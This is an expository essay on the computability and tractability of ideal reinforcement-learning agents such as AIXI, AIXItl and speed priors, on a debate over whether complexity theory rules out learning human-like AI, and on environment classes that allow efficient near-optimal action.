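$$W = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \sum_{e_{1:m}} \gamma_m r_m\, \nu(e_{1:m}).$$

Since rewards are never negative, running the hypotheses for longer can only raise this sum, so a program can approach it from below. This makes the value limit-computable. For a known environment that never stops responding, $V$ and $W$ are equal.

The same problem occurs in prediction. Leike and Hutter show that Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but that with some universal machines they are no longer limit computable if one removes the programs that print only a finite string.

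The table gives their results for AIXI. "Hard" entries apply to suitably chosen universal machines.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite horizon | in $\Delta_4$, $\Pi_2$-hard | in $\Delta_3$, $\Pi_2$-hard |
| AIXI, iterative value, finite lifetime | in $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | limit computable, $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI, recursive value, either horizon | in $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | limit computable, $\Sigma_1$-hard |
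| Agent that knows its computable environment | limit computable | computable |

For any single finite lifetime, there are only finitely many distinct policies, so some program has the best one hard-coded. The results for finite lifetimes therefore concern programs that must work for every lifetime. The table leaves open whether exact AIXI with the recursive value is limit computable.

### Can AIXI be approximated?

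*On the Computability of AIXI* states in its abstract that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation", but that an ε-optimal version with an infinite horizon is limit computable. These claims are consistent because they use different definitions of value. The first refers to the iterative value, for which even ε-optimal action can be $\Pi_2$-hard, and the second to the recursive value.

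Hutter had earlier written that a program could produce a series of outputs that converges to AIXI's exact action. But the outputs may never converge, even with a finite lifetime, because if the estimated values of two actions approach the same number, the action that currently looks better may keep changing.

With the recursive value and a tolerance of ε, the guesses eventually settle. But an agent has to act at some point, without being able to check whether its current guess is final. No program can always calculate in advance how long to wait. If one could, waiting that long would give a computable policy, and in the betting example that policy would solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter still treat limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, but other researchers dispute that standard.

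### AIXItl

AIXI is uncomputable because its hypotheses include programs that may run forever, so one remedy is to limit them to programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ computing steps. Hutter first considers using this smaller mixture in the AIXI formula. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 50 steps, expectimax multiplies the computation needed to evaluate the mixture by $4^{50}$. The resulting agent would outperform every agent within the limits that also plans by brute force, but Hutter considers this a poor guarantee, since a chess program that plans by brute force in a reasonable time plays badly.

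His alternative, AIXItl, searches for policies instead of environments. Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action together with an estimate of its future reward. A program could get selected by overestimating, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward under AIXI's full mixture. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the first action, it generates every string of $l_P$ bits and checks whether the string is a valid proof of this kind. It keeps the programs with a proof, provided they have at most $l$ bits.
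2. At each step, it runs every remaining program for up to $t$ computing steps. A program that doesn't finish in time gets an estimate of 0.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The true expected reward is uncomputable, but a program can approach it from below, so provable estimates can come arbitrarily close to it.

Each action takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ computing steps, where $l$ is the maximum program length in bits and $t$ is the maximum number of steps each program may run. A limit of $l = 300$ bits allows about 38 characters of text, which is very short for a program meant to act intelligently. There are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ different 300-bit strings. If each program may run for a billion steps, one action takes about $2 \times 10^{99}$ steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $6.5 \times 10^{73}$ years.

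The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. Searching all proofs of up to $l_P$ bits takes on the order of $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ steps, or about $10^{910}$ when $l_P$ is 3,000.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate of its expected reward is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. So AIXItl may pass over a program that plays excellent chess but can't prove a good lower bound on its expected reward, and choose a worse player with a higher proven bound. Hutter also notes that AIXItl can switch programs at every step, so each program has to be able to continue what another one started, which is difficult in the middle of a chess game.

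*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes an agent that is computable without these particular limits. The agent has no limit on program length and instead uses programming languages in which every program is certain to terminate. It also covers more environments than AIXItl.

### Levin search

AIXItl requires someone to choose the limits $l$ and $t$ in advance. Levin search instead raises both limits gradually. In phase $i$, it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, calculate that the first $k$ phases take $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps in total.

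A string $x$ first appears at about the phase given by its Kt complexity,

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \big\{ |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \big\},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the time program $p$ takes to print $x$. A 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps finishes in phase 20, after about 40 million steps in total. A 40-bit program with the same running time finishes in phase 50, after about $10^{17}$ steps. If the searcher can recognise a correct answer, Levin search finds it nearly as fast as the best program does, up to a factor that grows with $2^{|p|}$. That factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but it is enormous unless the program is very short.

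### Speed priors

A speed prior uses the same trade-off to weigh hypotheses. Filan and colleagues propose

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ starts with } x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Under $S_{Kt}$, doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Suppose a 10-bit program takes 1,000 steps to print the data and a 12-bit program takes 100. Solomonoff's prior favours the shorter program by 4 to 1, while $S_{Kt}$ favours the faster one by 2.5 to 1.

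Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, in 2002. Up to a constant factor, its formula is the one for $S_{Kt}$ with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$. Filan and colleagues proved the first bounds on how fast one can compute these priors and on how well $S_{Kt}$ predicts.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in $n$ predictions, if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence | order $\log n$ | order $\log n$ |
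| Extra loss on random sequences with probabilities that a program can estimate in polynomial time | unknown | at most order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ |
| Time to compute for any string | at most exponential, not polynomial | at most doubly exponential, not polynomial |
| Time to compute along a sequence that a polynomial-time program prints | polynomial | at most exponential |

Both algorithms run the phases of Levin search until the remaining programs contribute little. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the programs left after $k$ phases contribute at most $2^{-k}$, so ten phases, or about 18,000 steps, bring this below 0.001. For $S_{Kt}$, the corresponding bound is $2/(k+1)$, and getting it below 0.001 takes 2,000 phases and about $5 \times 10^{605}$ steps. For long strings, even 0.001 is far too large an error, because the priors can be exponentially small.

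The polynomial running time in the last row is less useful than it looks because it contains a factor of about $2^{2|p|}$, where $p$ is the program that prints the sequence. For a 300-bit program, this factor is about $4 \times 10^{180}$.

No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time in general. If one could, a program could print the opposite of each prediction in polynomial time. The prior would have to predict this sequence with few errors, since a polynomial-time program prints it, yet it would get every bit wrong. The same argument without the time limit shows that $M$ can't be computed. Any method that learns to predict every sequence in a class must lie outside that class. Limiting the hypotheses to polynomial time makes the predictor computable, but not in polynomial time.

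Choosing a specific polynomial in advance avoids this. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 approach by Vladimir Vovk in which each hypothesis must run within a chosen polynomial time bound and may read only a logarithmic number of program bits. With $c \log_2 n$ bits there are only about $n^c$ programs, so a predictor can go through them all in polynomial time. The predictor has no guarantee for sequences that need a slightly larger polynomial.

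An agent with an efficient predictor would still have to plan. The blind agent's worlds with a hidden clause are easy to simulate, so any useful time limit allows them as hypotheses, and planning in them is intractable even when the agent knows exactly which one it faces. Practical programs based on AIXI's ideas, such as MC-AIXI-CTW by Veness and colleagues, consider a much narrower class of environments.

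### Short explanations and one-way functions

Levin search, AIXItl and speed priors all find short programs by trying every possibility. Whether a much faster method exists is closely linked to a central question in cryptography.

An example from Hutter shows the link. An agent has to decrypt messages encrypted with a public key. A short program can do this by finding the key's prime factors, so AIXI needs very little data to learn the task. But that program is extremely slow, and Hutter notes that AIXItl could not find the factors in any practical amount of preparation time.

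A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, it is computable, because we can run every short enough program for $t(n)$ steps. For a 300-bit string, though, this again means trying up to about $2^{300}$ programs.

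Liu and Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average". This holds for every polynomial $t(n) \geq (1+\varepsilon)n$ with $\varepsilon > 0$. Mild hardness means that for some polynomial $p$, every efficient randomised algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of all $n$-bit strings. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) specifies that this must be true at all sufficiently large lengths. If $p(n) = n^2$, for example, an algorithm may be right on all but one in a million strings of 1,000 bits.

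Pseudorandom generators, which exist if and only if one-way functions do, help explain why the two problems are related. One might turn 100 random bits into 1,000 bits that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from random ones. The output has a program of little more than 100 bits, namely the generator and its input. Fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings have a program shorter than 990 bits, so an efficient algorithm for computing $K^t$ could tell the generator's output from random bits. But these outputs are a tiny fraction of all strings, so this alone doesn't show that $K^t$ is hard to compute for a typical string. Liu and Pass's theorem covers strings drawn uniformly at random, and it also holds in the other direction.

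If one-way functions exist, symmetry of information also fails for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, a result that *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits to Longpré and Mocas. Under this rule, which the theory of unbounded complexity relies on, describing two objects takes about the same total number of bits whichever one comes first. Take two random 500-bit primes and their product. The primes take about 1,000 bits to describe, and the product then takes almost no extra bits. If the product comes first, it also takes about 1,000 bits, and the primes then take almost no extra bits because a slow program can factor the product. Under a time limit, specifying the primes after the product may take hundreds of extra bits.

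The NP-hardness results for planning concern worst cases, whereas Liu and Pass's theorem is about random strings. The theorem still has limited relevance to agents, because a random string has hardly any structure to find. If the string is $n$ bits long, a guess of about $n$ bits is nearly always close to its true complexity, and only the exact value is hard to compute.

*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) is closer to the situation of an agent, whose data come from an environment that may have plenty of structure. It proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient random process produces strings that are hard, on average, to compress to nearly their shortest length. If cryptography is secure, no efficient method can find near-shortest descriptions for the data from every efficient random process. The process on which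 a method fails could be an encryption scheme, however, and data from other sources may be much easier to compress.

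## Do these results limit real agents or discredit the ideal?

Most hardness theorems for planning and learning concern the worst case, but a real agent faces only the problems in its environment. Researchers disagree about how far the theorems apply to such agents, and about whether an ideal that no machine can reach is useful to a theory of agency.

### Must a mind be tractable?

A brain has limited time and cells, so it can compute only what is feasible with those resources. This is the tractable cognition thesis, which the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended in 2008. It restricts which theories of the mind can be true. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people always find the plan with the highest expected reward, even when they see only part of their situation. Finding such plans is PSPACE-complete, so under the thesis people can't be doing this in general. According to *Reclaiming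 AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the usual response is to look for a minimal change that makes the theory tractable and keeps its main idea. If no such change exists, the main idea is in doubt.

According to defenders of the thesis, it doesn't help the psychologist to say that people only approximate the best plan until someone defines the approximation and bounds its error. Coming within a fixed percentage of the best score can be as hard as finding it, as it is for the blind agent with a hidden clause. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued that Bayesian theories of cognition stay intractable under several definitions of approximation, unless the theories restrict the situations they cover.

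Calling the method a heuristic raises the same difficulty. A fast heuristic computes something in polynomial time, but if nobody can bound its error, there is little reason to call the result an approximation of the best plan, and the psychologist still has to explain what the heuristic computes.

This is a good argument against a careless explanation, but it doesn't show that heuristics fail. An agent can do well with a rule that works in its environment, even if no one has proved a bound for it. The open question is what such environments have in common that makes these rules work.

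### Hard problems with easy instances

Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet programs routinely solve formulas with tens of thousands of variables from chip design and software testing. The same programs can take impractically long on the hardest random formulas, even those with fewer than a thousand variables. A formula's size is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

Some formulas are easy for a clear reason. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) mentions 2-SAT, in which every clause has only two parts. The clause "x or y" means that if x is false, y must be true. Each choice forces others, and a program only has to follow these chains of forced choices. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, "true" leads to "false" and "false" leads back to "true". With three parts per clause, making one part false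 still leaves a choice between the other two, so the chains branch.

Fixed-parameter tractability is a way to describe such structure precisely. Besides the size $n$ of a problem, it uses a second number $k$ that measures some feature of the instance. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if a program can solve it in time

$$f(k) \cdot n^c,$$

where $f$ may grow as fast as it likes and the constant $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. All the exponential growth is then in $k$, and large instances are manageable if $k$ is small.

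Planning for a list of $k$ deterministic worlds is an example, because the exponential growth comes only from the number of sets of worlds that could still be possible. Suppose the worlds share the same 1,000 states and the agent always sees its state. For ten worlds, backward induction has to handle about a million combinations of a state and a set of possible worlds. Ten times as many states would give ten times as many combinations, but forty worlds with the original 1,000 states would give about $10^{15}$.

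Van Rooij argued in 2008 that theories of cognition should meet this standard, because requiring polynomial time for every input might exclude true theories. A psychologist could then keep an NP-hard model by naming a suitable $k$ and showing that it stays small in the situations people face. But a small parameter doesn't always make a problem tractable. For example, 3SAT is NP-complete even though each clause has only three literals.

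A problem is average-case hard if every efficient program fails on a noticeable share of instances drawn from a particular distribution. The same task can be easy under one distribution and hard under another. For example, a large random number is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 with probability 77%, so trying those four is usually enough to find a prime factor. But if the number is the product of two random 500-bit primes, no known method finds a factor in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer.

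Nobody knows whether worst-case hardness guarantees that hard instances can be generated efficiently. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo used the name "Heuristica" for a possible world in which P differs from NP, but NP problems are easy on average for every distribution that an efficient program can generate. The NP-hardness theorems for planning would all be true in Heuristica, but agents would rarely encounter hard instances. There would also be no one-way functions, and efficient programs could learn to predict data from efficient random processes. Most cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, and therefore that we don't live in Heuristica.

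The distribution also affects how many examples a learner needs. In 2026, Blanc, Koch and colleagues described a set of yes-or-no rules that takes exponentially many examples to learn if the examples can come from any distribution, but only polynomial time if an efficient program generates them. The exponential bound depends on a collection of inputs too complicated for any efficient process to produce, and the researchers argue that such inputs are unlikely to arise in the real world.

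### A claimed proof about human-like AI

Van Rooij and colleagues apply a worst-case theorem to the practical question of whether machine learning can produce a system that behaves like a person. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

In the formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the behaviours that people might show in situation $s$. Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She needs a program $A$ of at most $K$ bits with

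$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and four of them are human-like in each situation. Guessing succeeds 0.39% of the time. With a margin of 1 in 10,000, a success rate of 0.41% is enough. Her method can fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

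Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human behaviour comes from a computation, so a suitable program exists. They prove that no tractable method can find one, assuming, as other results of this kind do, that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a set of random $n$-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether an efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, given a guarantee that one of these is true.

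Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could run it on the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour, and then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beats a coin flip, a good predictor exists, and if many attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one. This procedure would quickly solve Hirahara's problem, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

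Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, so they regard their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They infer that any system built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They apply this conclusion to language, reasoning and perception separately, as well as to the whole mind. Building the parts one by one and then combining them wouldn't help, because if both steps were tractable, the whole task would be too.

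### Does the theorem apply to people?

The proof needs a method that works on any data an efficient program can generate, because the strings in Hirahara's problem may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy objects that human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. Records of human chess games, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn well from such records and still fail on the strings in the proof.

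He shows that if this didn't matter, the same steps would also work for labelled photographs. They would prove that no program can learn to classify ImageNet, a large image collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. They would also rule out learning whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is a trivial task.

The lower-bound claim fails for the same reason. Dr. Ingenia's cleaner data makes her task easier than a real engineer's, but it could still be harder overall because her method must work for every efficiently generated distribution. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling a specific formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when the formula might be an instance of 2-SAT.

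One could try to repair the proof by finding hard distributions within human behaviour. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption, and nobody can learn to predict well-encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy answers that the data would normally include the intermediate steps people write down, which may make learning much easier. If someone removes those steps or hides the key, the failure to learn is unsurprising and has little to do with human-like behaviour. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and cover learners whose built-in biases happen to suit human data.

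This objection shows that the proof fails as a result about people. The proof still gives a theorem about learning from arbitrary data, but that theorem is close to what theorists already knew. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human-like behaviour is tractable.

The exchange has progressed little since. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. That year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* restated the original conclusion more strongly, predicting that the sun will die before machine learning creates human-level AI.

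Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth has already produced creatures that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would sooner doubt that P differs from NP than accept such an unlikely event. But we need not accept either, because intractability describes how effort grows across an infinite family of problems, and evolution had to solve only one of them, with billions of years to do it. That one may have been easy even if P differs from NP, just as a SAT formula is easy to solve if it happens to be 2-SAT.

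Van Rooij and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that the performance of existing AI systems "cannot scale up", and that their apparent human likeness disappears under rigorous testing. Test scores have risen steeply since then. In the spring, the best AI system scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

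These results count against the prediction that performance can't improve much on difficult tasks. They can't refute the theorem, because it concerns all efficiently generated distributions and arbitrarily long situations. They also don't show that the systems are like people. A program may solve a puzzle in a way no person would, and a system that beats the best human debaters departs from typical human behaviour.

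The theorem requires only slightly better performance than chance, which is a much lower standard than any of these tests set. Language models correctly predict the next word of human writing far more often than random guessing from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words would. So a modest version of Dr. Ingenia's task seems feasible for texts of the length people write. Experiments are needed to determine how closely such systems resemble people beyond that.

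### Solving the unlimited version first

AIXI is meant to define what an agent should try to do, not to describe a real mind, so its uncomputability doesn't refute it the way intractability can refute a theory of cognition. Critics can instead ask whether anyone needs a definition that no machine can satisfy.

In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy recounts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study the risks of advanced AI, spent most of its effort on mathematical foundations of this kind before it turned to policy. MIRI's researchers argued for first working out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power. They reasoned that someone who can't do even that doesn't yet understand the problem, and that a faster computer won't help.

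Chess was their favourite example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play it perfectly, by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. He estimated about $10^{120}$ lines to examine, so the method was useless in practice. But it gave programmers a definite target to approximate, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion.

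The chess example supports AIXI less than it seems to, because perfect chess is computable and AIXI isn't. The shortcuts that made chess programs strong also came from features of chess, such as the rough value of each piece, rather than from the definition of perfect play. An ideal can define what counts as a good approximation without showing that a feasible one exists.

Leike and Hutter require more of an ideal. They hold that it must be limit computable, so that some ordinary program can approach it. Otherwise, they say, it would be "useless to guide practical research". They state this as a postulate and don't argue for it at length. AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value and an infinite horizon fails this test, while their ε-optimal version passes.

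The test is too lenient and may also be too strict. The halting problem passes it, but the guesses are of little use because any "no" might still change to "yes". The test may be too strict because Leike and Hutter mention impressive applications that AIXI inspired years before they published a version that meets their standard for an infinite horizon. Those applications plan only a limited number of steps ahead, so they are weak evidence against the test, but they suggest that researchers can use the structure of an ideal without approximating all of it.

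In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy regards AIXI as a useful toy model for studying how a preference for simple hypotheses works together with learning and planning, but she considers its uncomputability a major limitation. She also lists other problems, several of which would remain even with unlimited computing power. One is that AIXI's objective depends only on what it observes, so the model doesn't cover an agent that cares about something it can't observe, such as how many people have malaria. One can replace that number with its expected value given the observations, but assumptions that are natural for the original goal may make no sense for the new one.

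Unlike scientists, AIXI also looks for short programs that generate its own observations. Physicists look for simple equations for particles and fields. Equations for the colours at each point on someone's retina would be very complicated, even if the physics behind them were simple.

The discovery of these flaws counts in favour of MIRI's method, because they are easier to see in a model that ignores how much computation an agent needs.

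### Starting from the agents that exist

Some researchers think that searching for an ideal is the wrong place to start. They consider it an empirical question how learnable our universe is, which built-in biases suit it and how well common learning algorithms generalise. The answers constrain real intelligent systems, and a definition of perfect rationality does not provide them.

Neural networks are their best example. Kosoy tells Petillo that training one network to imitate another is provably infeasible in some situations, yet networks often succeed on real problems. Presumably the world has some structure that makes it learnable, but nobody has described that structure mathematically beyond a few simple cases. An empiricist can take this as a reason to study trained networks directly.

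Kosoy takes this as a reason to want more theory. Without a theory, she argues, it is hard to be confident that findings about today's systems will hold in new domains or for new algorithms. She compares this to designing engines, which is much easier for someone who knows what heat and temperature are, even if they never calculate anything. She also wants a theory that covers people and possible aliens as well as machines, which a theory built around current algorithms would not do.

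But she agrees that a theory of ideal agents is incomplete, because it doesn't determine which systems in the world are agents or how good they are. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that rates a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible rating. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the ratings depend on the choice of universal machine, and that there is no useful limit on how much this choice can change them. It also points out that the ratings depend on treating part of the agent's input as its reward.

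Letting the observer choose the objective doesn't solve this by itself, because any policy is optimal for an objective that rewards following exactly that policy. For example, a broken thermostat that never switches on is a perfect agent if its goal is to stay off. A descriptive theory therefore also needs a principle for deciding which goals to attribute to a system. Kosoy believes such a principle can be found, while Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behaviour alone can't determine the goal. John Wentworth's "selection theorems" programme is related work on how processes such as evolution give rise to agents.

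### What carries over to a bounded agent

The value of an ideal also depends on whether its proven properties hold for agents with limited computing power. Limits on what the ideal can achieve also apply to these agents, because an unlimited agent could follow any policy that a program follows. For example, no policy has low regret in both of the worlds with two irreversible actions, so no program does either.

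The ideal predictor's successes often don't carry over to efficient predictors. Suppose a pseudorandom generator and its secret seed together form a 1,000-bit program that prints a million bits. Solomonoff's predictor assigns probability 1/2 or less to the true next bit at most 1,000 times. If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor without the seed does hardly better than guessing and makes about 500,000 mistakes. The guarantee that makes Solomonoff's theory attractive therefore fails completely for the efficient predictor, and more data doesn't help.

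A bounded agent that scores close to the ideal may still behave quite differently. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy can be within 0.01 of the best average but score zero in worlds with a total probability of 1%. A proof that the ideal agent avoids some disaster in every world therefore doesn't show that a near-optimal agent does too. The proof is more useful if it also gives a minimum loss in score. For example, if pulling a certain lever always lowers the expected score by at least 0.2, a policy within 0.01 of the best can pull it with a probability of at most 5%.

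A theorem's assumptions can also fail for a bounded agent. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. They consider this a weak assumption for AIXI, because AIXI has so many hypotheses. A bounded agent can only use hypotheses it can simulate, and the real world is usually not one of them.

Finally, a bounded agent has to decide how long to think, which AIXI never does. A chess player with a minute left on the clock, for example, has to choose how much of it to use on the next move. A theory in which thinking takes no time can't be used to make that choice.

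## Which classes of environment allow efficient near-optimal action?

Near-optimal action is provably feasible, or close to it, if the environments an agent might face are restricted enough. The known classes of environment differ in which obstacle the restriction removes and in how much of the real world they can still describe.

### Small worlds that start over

The simplest class consists of worlds with few states and no permanent traps, where the agent can always see which state it is in. Many theorems apply only to worlds that restart after a fixed number of steps, which rules out permanent traps because a bad move can do harm only until the next restart.

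The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at first, so it counts what happens after each action in each state. Before every episode it plans by backward induction, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and adding a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus leads the agent to try these actions. Each one either turns out to be good, or the agent learns that it isn't and the bonus fades.

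Mohammad Azar, Ian Osband and Rémi Munos proved in 2017 that a method of this kind has a total regret of order

$$H\sqrt{SAN}$$

after $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, for large enough $N$ and apart from logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, and each reward is between 0 and 1. With ten states, two actions and twenty steps per episode, the formula gives about 8,900 points after 10,000 episodes, or 4.5% of the 200,000 points at stake. After a million episodes it gives 0.45%. Planning takes about $S^2AH$ = 4,000 multiplications per episode, so a million episodes need four billion, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds.

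Restarts aren't essential. In 2010, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer proved a bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$ for an agent that acts in one unbroken run. Here $T$ is the number of steps and $D$ is the diameter, which, as in the password game, measures travel time between states. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing in an environment that has one.

Both bounds and the running time grow with the number of states, which excludes almost any world made of many objects.

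### Many states but few features

Linear MDPs remove the dependence on the number of states. The agent still sees the state, and it knows $d$ features $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_d$ of each state and action. The transition probabilities and rewards have the form

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_i(s'), \qquad R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_i,$$

where the agent doesn't know $\mu_i$ and $\theta_i$. In the easiest case to picture, each $\mu_i$ is a fixed probability distribution over next states. The action only determines how likely the world is to draw the next state from each of these $d$ distributions.

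The value of an action is then a weighted sum of the features, whatever the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent can learn the $d$ weights for each time step by ordinary linear regression. The hardness results of Kane and colleagues, described earlier, concern worlds in which only the values under the best policy are linear. In such worlds, an agent whose policy is not yet optimal may be fitting a linear function to values that aren't linear in the features.

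Chi Jin, Zhuoran Yang, Zhaoran Wang and Michael Jordan proved in 2020 that regression with an exploration bonus has regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4N}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and running time of order $d^2AHN^2$. Neither depends on the number of states. But with $d = 20$ features and $H = 20$ steps per episode, the guarantee is not useful until the agent has completed $d^3H^2$ = 3.2 million episodes, because the regret formula exceeds the total reward at stake before then.

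Linear MDPs also need a very large number of features to represent many deterministic environments. The transition probabilities of a linear MDP with $d$ features form a matrix of rank at most $d$, with a row for each state and action. If every action is deterministic and every state can follow some other, the rank equals the number of states, so chess would need as many features as it has positions. A linear MDP can have few features and a huge number of states only if its actions spread probability over many next states.

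Golowich and colleagues describe small and linear MDPs as among the few models in which efficient learning is possible from start to finish. Both require the agent to see the state.

### Sensors that tell beliefs apart

Planning with hidden states is intractable in general, but the hardness proofs rely on agents that get little or no information from their observations. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi studied the case where every observation is at least somewhat informative.

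Let $b$ and $b'$ be two beliefs about the state, and let $\mathbb{O}b$ be the probabilities of the possible observations if the state is distributed according to $b$. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for every pair of beliefs,

$$\|\mathbb{O}b - \mathbb{O}b'\|_1 \;\geq\; \gamma\,\|b - b'\|_1.$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Beliefs that differ a lot must therefore predict clearly different observations. γ is 1 for a perfect sensor, 0 for a blind agent, and 1/2 for a sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. As far as the three authors knew, no one had found a provably good subexponential planner even for the half-random sensor.

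For example, a world might have two states, 1 and 2, and a sensor that reports state 1 correctly with probability 0.8 and state 2 correctly with probability 0.7. If the agent assigns probability $b$ to state 1, it expects the report "1" with probability $0.3 + 0.5b$. Any change in $b$ changes this probability by half as much, so γ = 0.5.

The definition does not restrict how actions change the state. The authors consider this an important advantage, because the dynamics of a system are often fixed, but an engineer may be able to install a better sensor.

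### How observations make the past irrelevant

Suppose two observers watch the same robot. One knows its full history, while the other has just arrived and considers all states equally likely. From then on, both see the same actions and observations and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In an observable world, the newcomer's belief soon comes close to the other's. Researchers call this filter stability, since "filter" means the rule that updates a belief.

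In the two-state sensor example, suppose the true state is 1 and never changes, and the first observer knows this. The newcomer starts with a 50% belief in state 1, so the distance between the two observers' beliefs is 1. The sensor reports "1" with probability 0.8, which raises the newcomer's belief in state 1 to 73% and reduces the distance to 0.55. Otherwise it wrongly reports "2", which lowers that belief to 22% and increases the distance to 1.56. The average distance is 0.75 after one report and about 0.13 after ten.

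The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. An action can't increase the divergence between two beliefs, because it applies the same random change to both. An observation $y$ can increase it, as in the example, but on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_y \,\|\, b'_y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, b') - \mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{O}b \,\|\, \mathbb{O}b'),$$

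where $b_y$ and $b'_y$ are the updated beliefs. The average falls by the divergence between the two predictions of the observation, which observability keeps from being too small.

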